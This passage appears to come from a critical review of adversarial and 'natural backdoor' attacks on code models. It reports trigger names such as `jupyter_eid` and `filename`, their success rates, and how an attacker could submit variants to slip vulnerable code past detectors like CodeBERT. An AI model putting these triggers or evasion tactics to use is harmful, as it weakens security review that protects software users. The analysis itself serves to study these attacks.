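where $x \oplus t$ is a program with the name put in, $f$ is the model and $\ell$ is its loss for the output $y$. The average runs over a small set of ordinary programs. ALERT looks for names that fool the model on one program, while this search looks for a single name that works on many. It uses only name parts that fit the language's naming conventions, but nothing in the formula favours names that a programmer would choose.

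The table shows how often the names succeeded, averaged over the target outputs for each task. In summarisation, a name succeeds if it turns a word such as "close" into its opposite. In repair, where the model corrects faulty code, it must do the same to a symbol such as `true`.

| Model | Vulnerability detection | Summarisation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.65% | 5.80% | 5.85% |
| CodeT5 | 6.39% | 13.30% | 3.11% |
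| UniXcoder | 68.06% | 3.64% | 2.29% |
| StarCoder | not tested | 5.40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder | not tested | 7.10% | not tested |

The change from "close" to "open" in the StarCoder example had a success rate of 3.92%, so the example is not typical of what happens when someone uses the name. The versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder were small, with little more than a billion parameters each. Chen and colleagues also tested three names on GPT-3.5, after finding them in a small model trained to imitate it. One worked 12% of the time and the other two failed.

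The high rates in vulnerability detection come from the same FFmpeg and QEMU functions on which ALERT appeared strong. The three detectors were only 60.4% to 65.6% accurate, so lucky guesses by the detectors may again account for part of the success. They can't account for all of it, because CodeT5 was much harder to fool than CodeBERT despite being no more accurate.

To estimate how common such names are in real code, Chen and colleagues counted the parts of each name rather than the whole name. In a collection of Python functions, "jupyter" appears in 0.03% of samples and "eid" in 0.05%. A search of GitHub returned about 10,900 Python files that contain both. These figures don't show that anyone has ever written `jupyter_eid`, and a file that contains the two parts in different places wouldn't necessarily affect the model. Chen and colleagues concede that another of the names, `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`,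 which made CodeBERT miss a vulnerability, may seem unusual.

One of their triggers, `filename`, is an ordinary name that appears in 3.66% of the Python samples. In a code search for "Read credentials from file", changing `path` to `filename` moved an insecure program containing a hard-coded secret key from sixth place to second. This is better evidence that everyday names can shift a model's output. It is less clear that the new ranking is a mistake, since a person looking for code that reads a file might also take the name as a sign of relevance.

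Biased training data seems to be part of the cause. Some words appear unusually often in programs whose descriptions contain the target word, and removing such a word from a trigger weakened it much more than removing other parts did. But when Chen and colleagues tested the most biased words alone, those words worked only slightly better than random ones. Most of the effective triggers were combinations such as `rite_Length_Write_Write_Write`, which a reviewer would be unlikely to accept. "Natural" in "natural backdoor" therefore refers to how the weakness arose, and the names can look as strange as MHM's.

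The detectors' ordinary errors are stronger evidence that they fail on natural code, because CodeBERT misclassified more than a third of the test functions with no variables renamed.

### Finding an input and making one

Suppose a model gets a share $q$ of natural inputs wrong. If an attacker picks $n$ of them independently, the chance that at least one fools the model is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

EVA-02 misclassifies 3.6% of undisputed photographs, so the chance of at least one error is about 52% for 20 such photographs and 98% for 100. Someone who only wants to show publicly that a classifier makes mistakes can therefore do so with unaltered photographs, without an attack algorithm.

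Most attackers have less choice about which picture to submit. A banned visitor, for example, has to get their own face past the camera, so a photograph of a misclassified dragonfly doesn't help them. If an attacker has to submit one particular photograph unaltered, the attack works only if the model already misclassifies it. Attack success rates count only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a model's error rate on ImageNet-A can't be used as an attack success rate, however natural the pictures are.

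An attacker who needs a particular object in the picture can still photograph it again from another angle or distance. The swimming alligator suggests that this sometimes works, since the model's answer changed from one picture to the next. But 20 photographs of one object resemble each other, so the chance that at least one succeeds is probably well below 52%. The attacker can also change the scene instead of editing the photograph. Jia and colleagues tested models on pictures of objects to which someone had attached a label with the wrong word, and the hardened CLIP models got only 31.6% right. People would see the label too, and might wonder why it was there.

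The same difference applies to code. An attacker who only needs to get some vulnerable function past CodeBERT could write several and submit one that it misses. An attacker who needs a specific flaw in a specific program has far fewer versions to choose from, and if the detector catches the first, they have to rename identifiers or rewrite the code.
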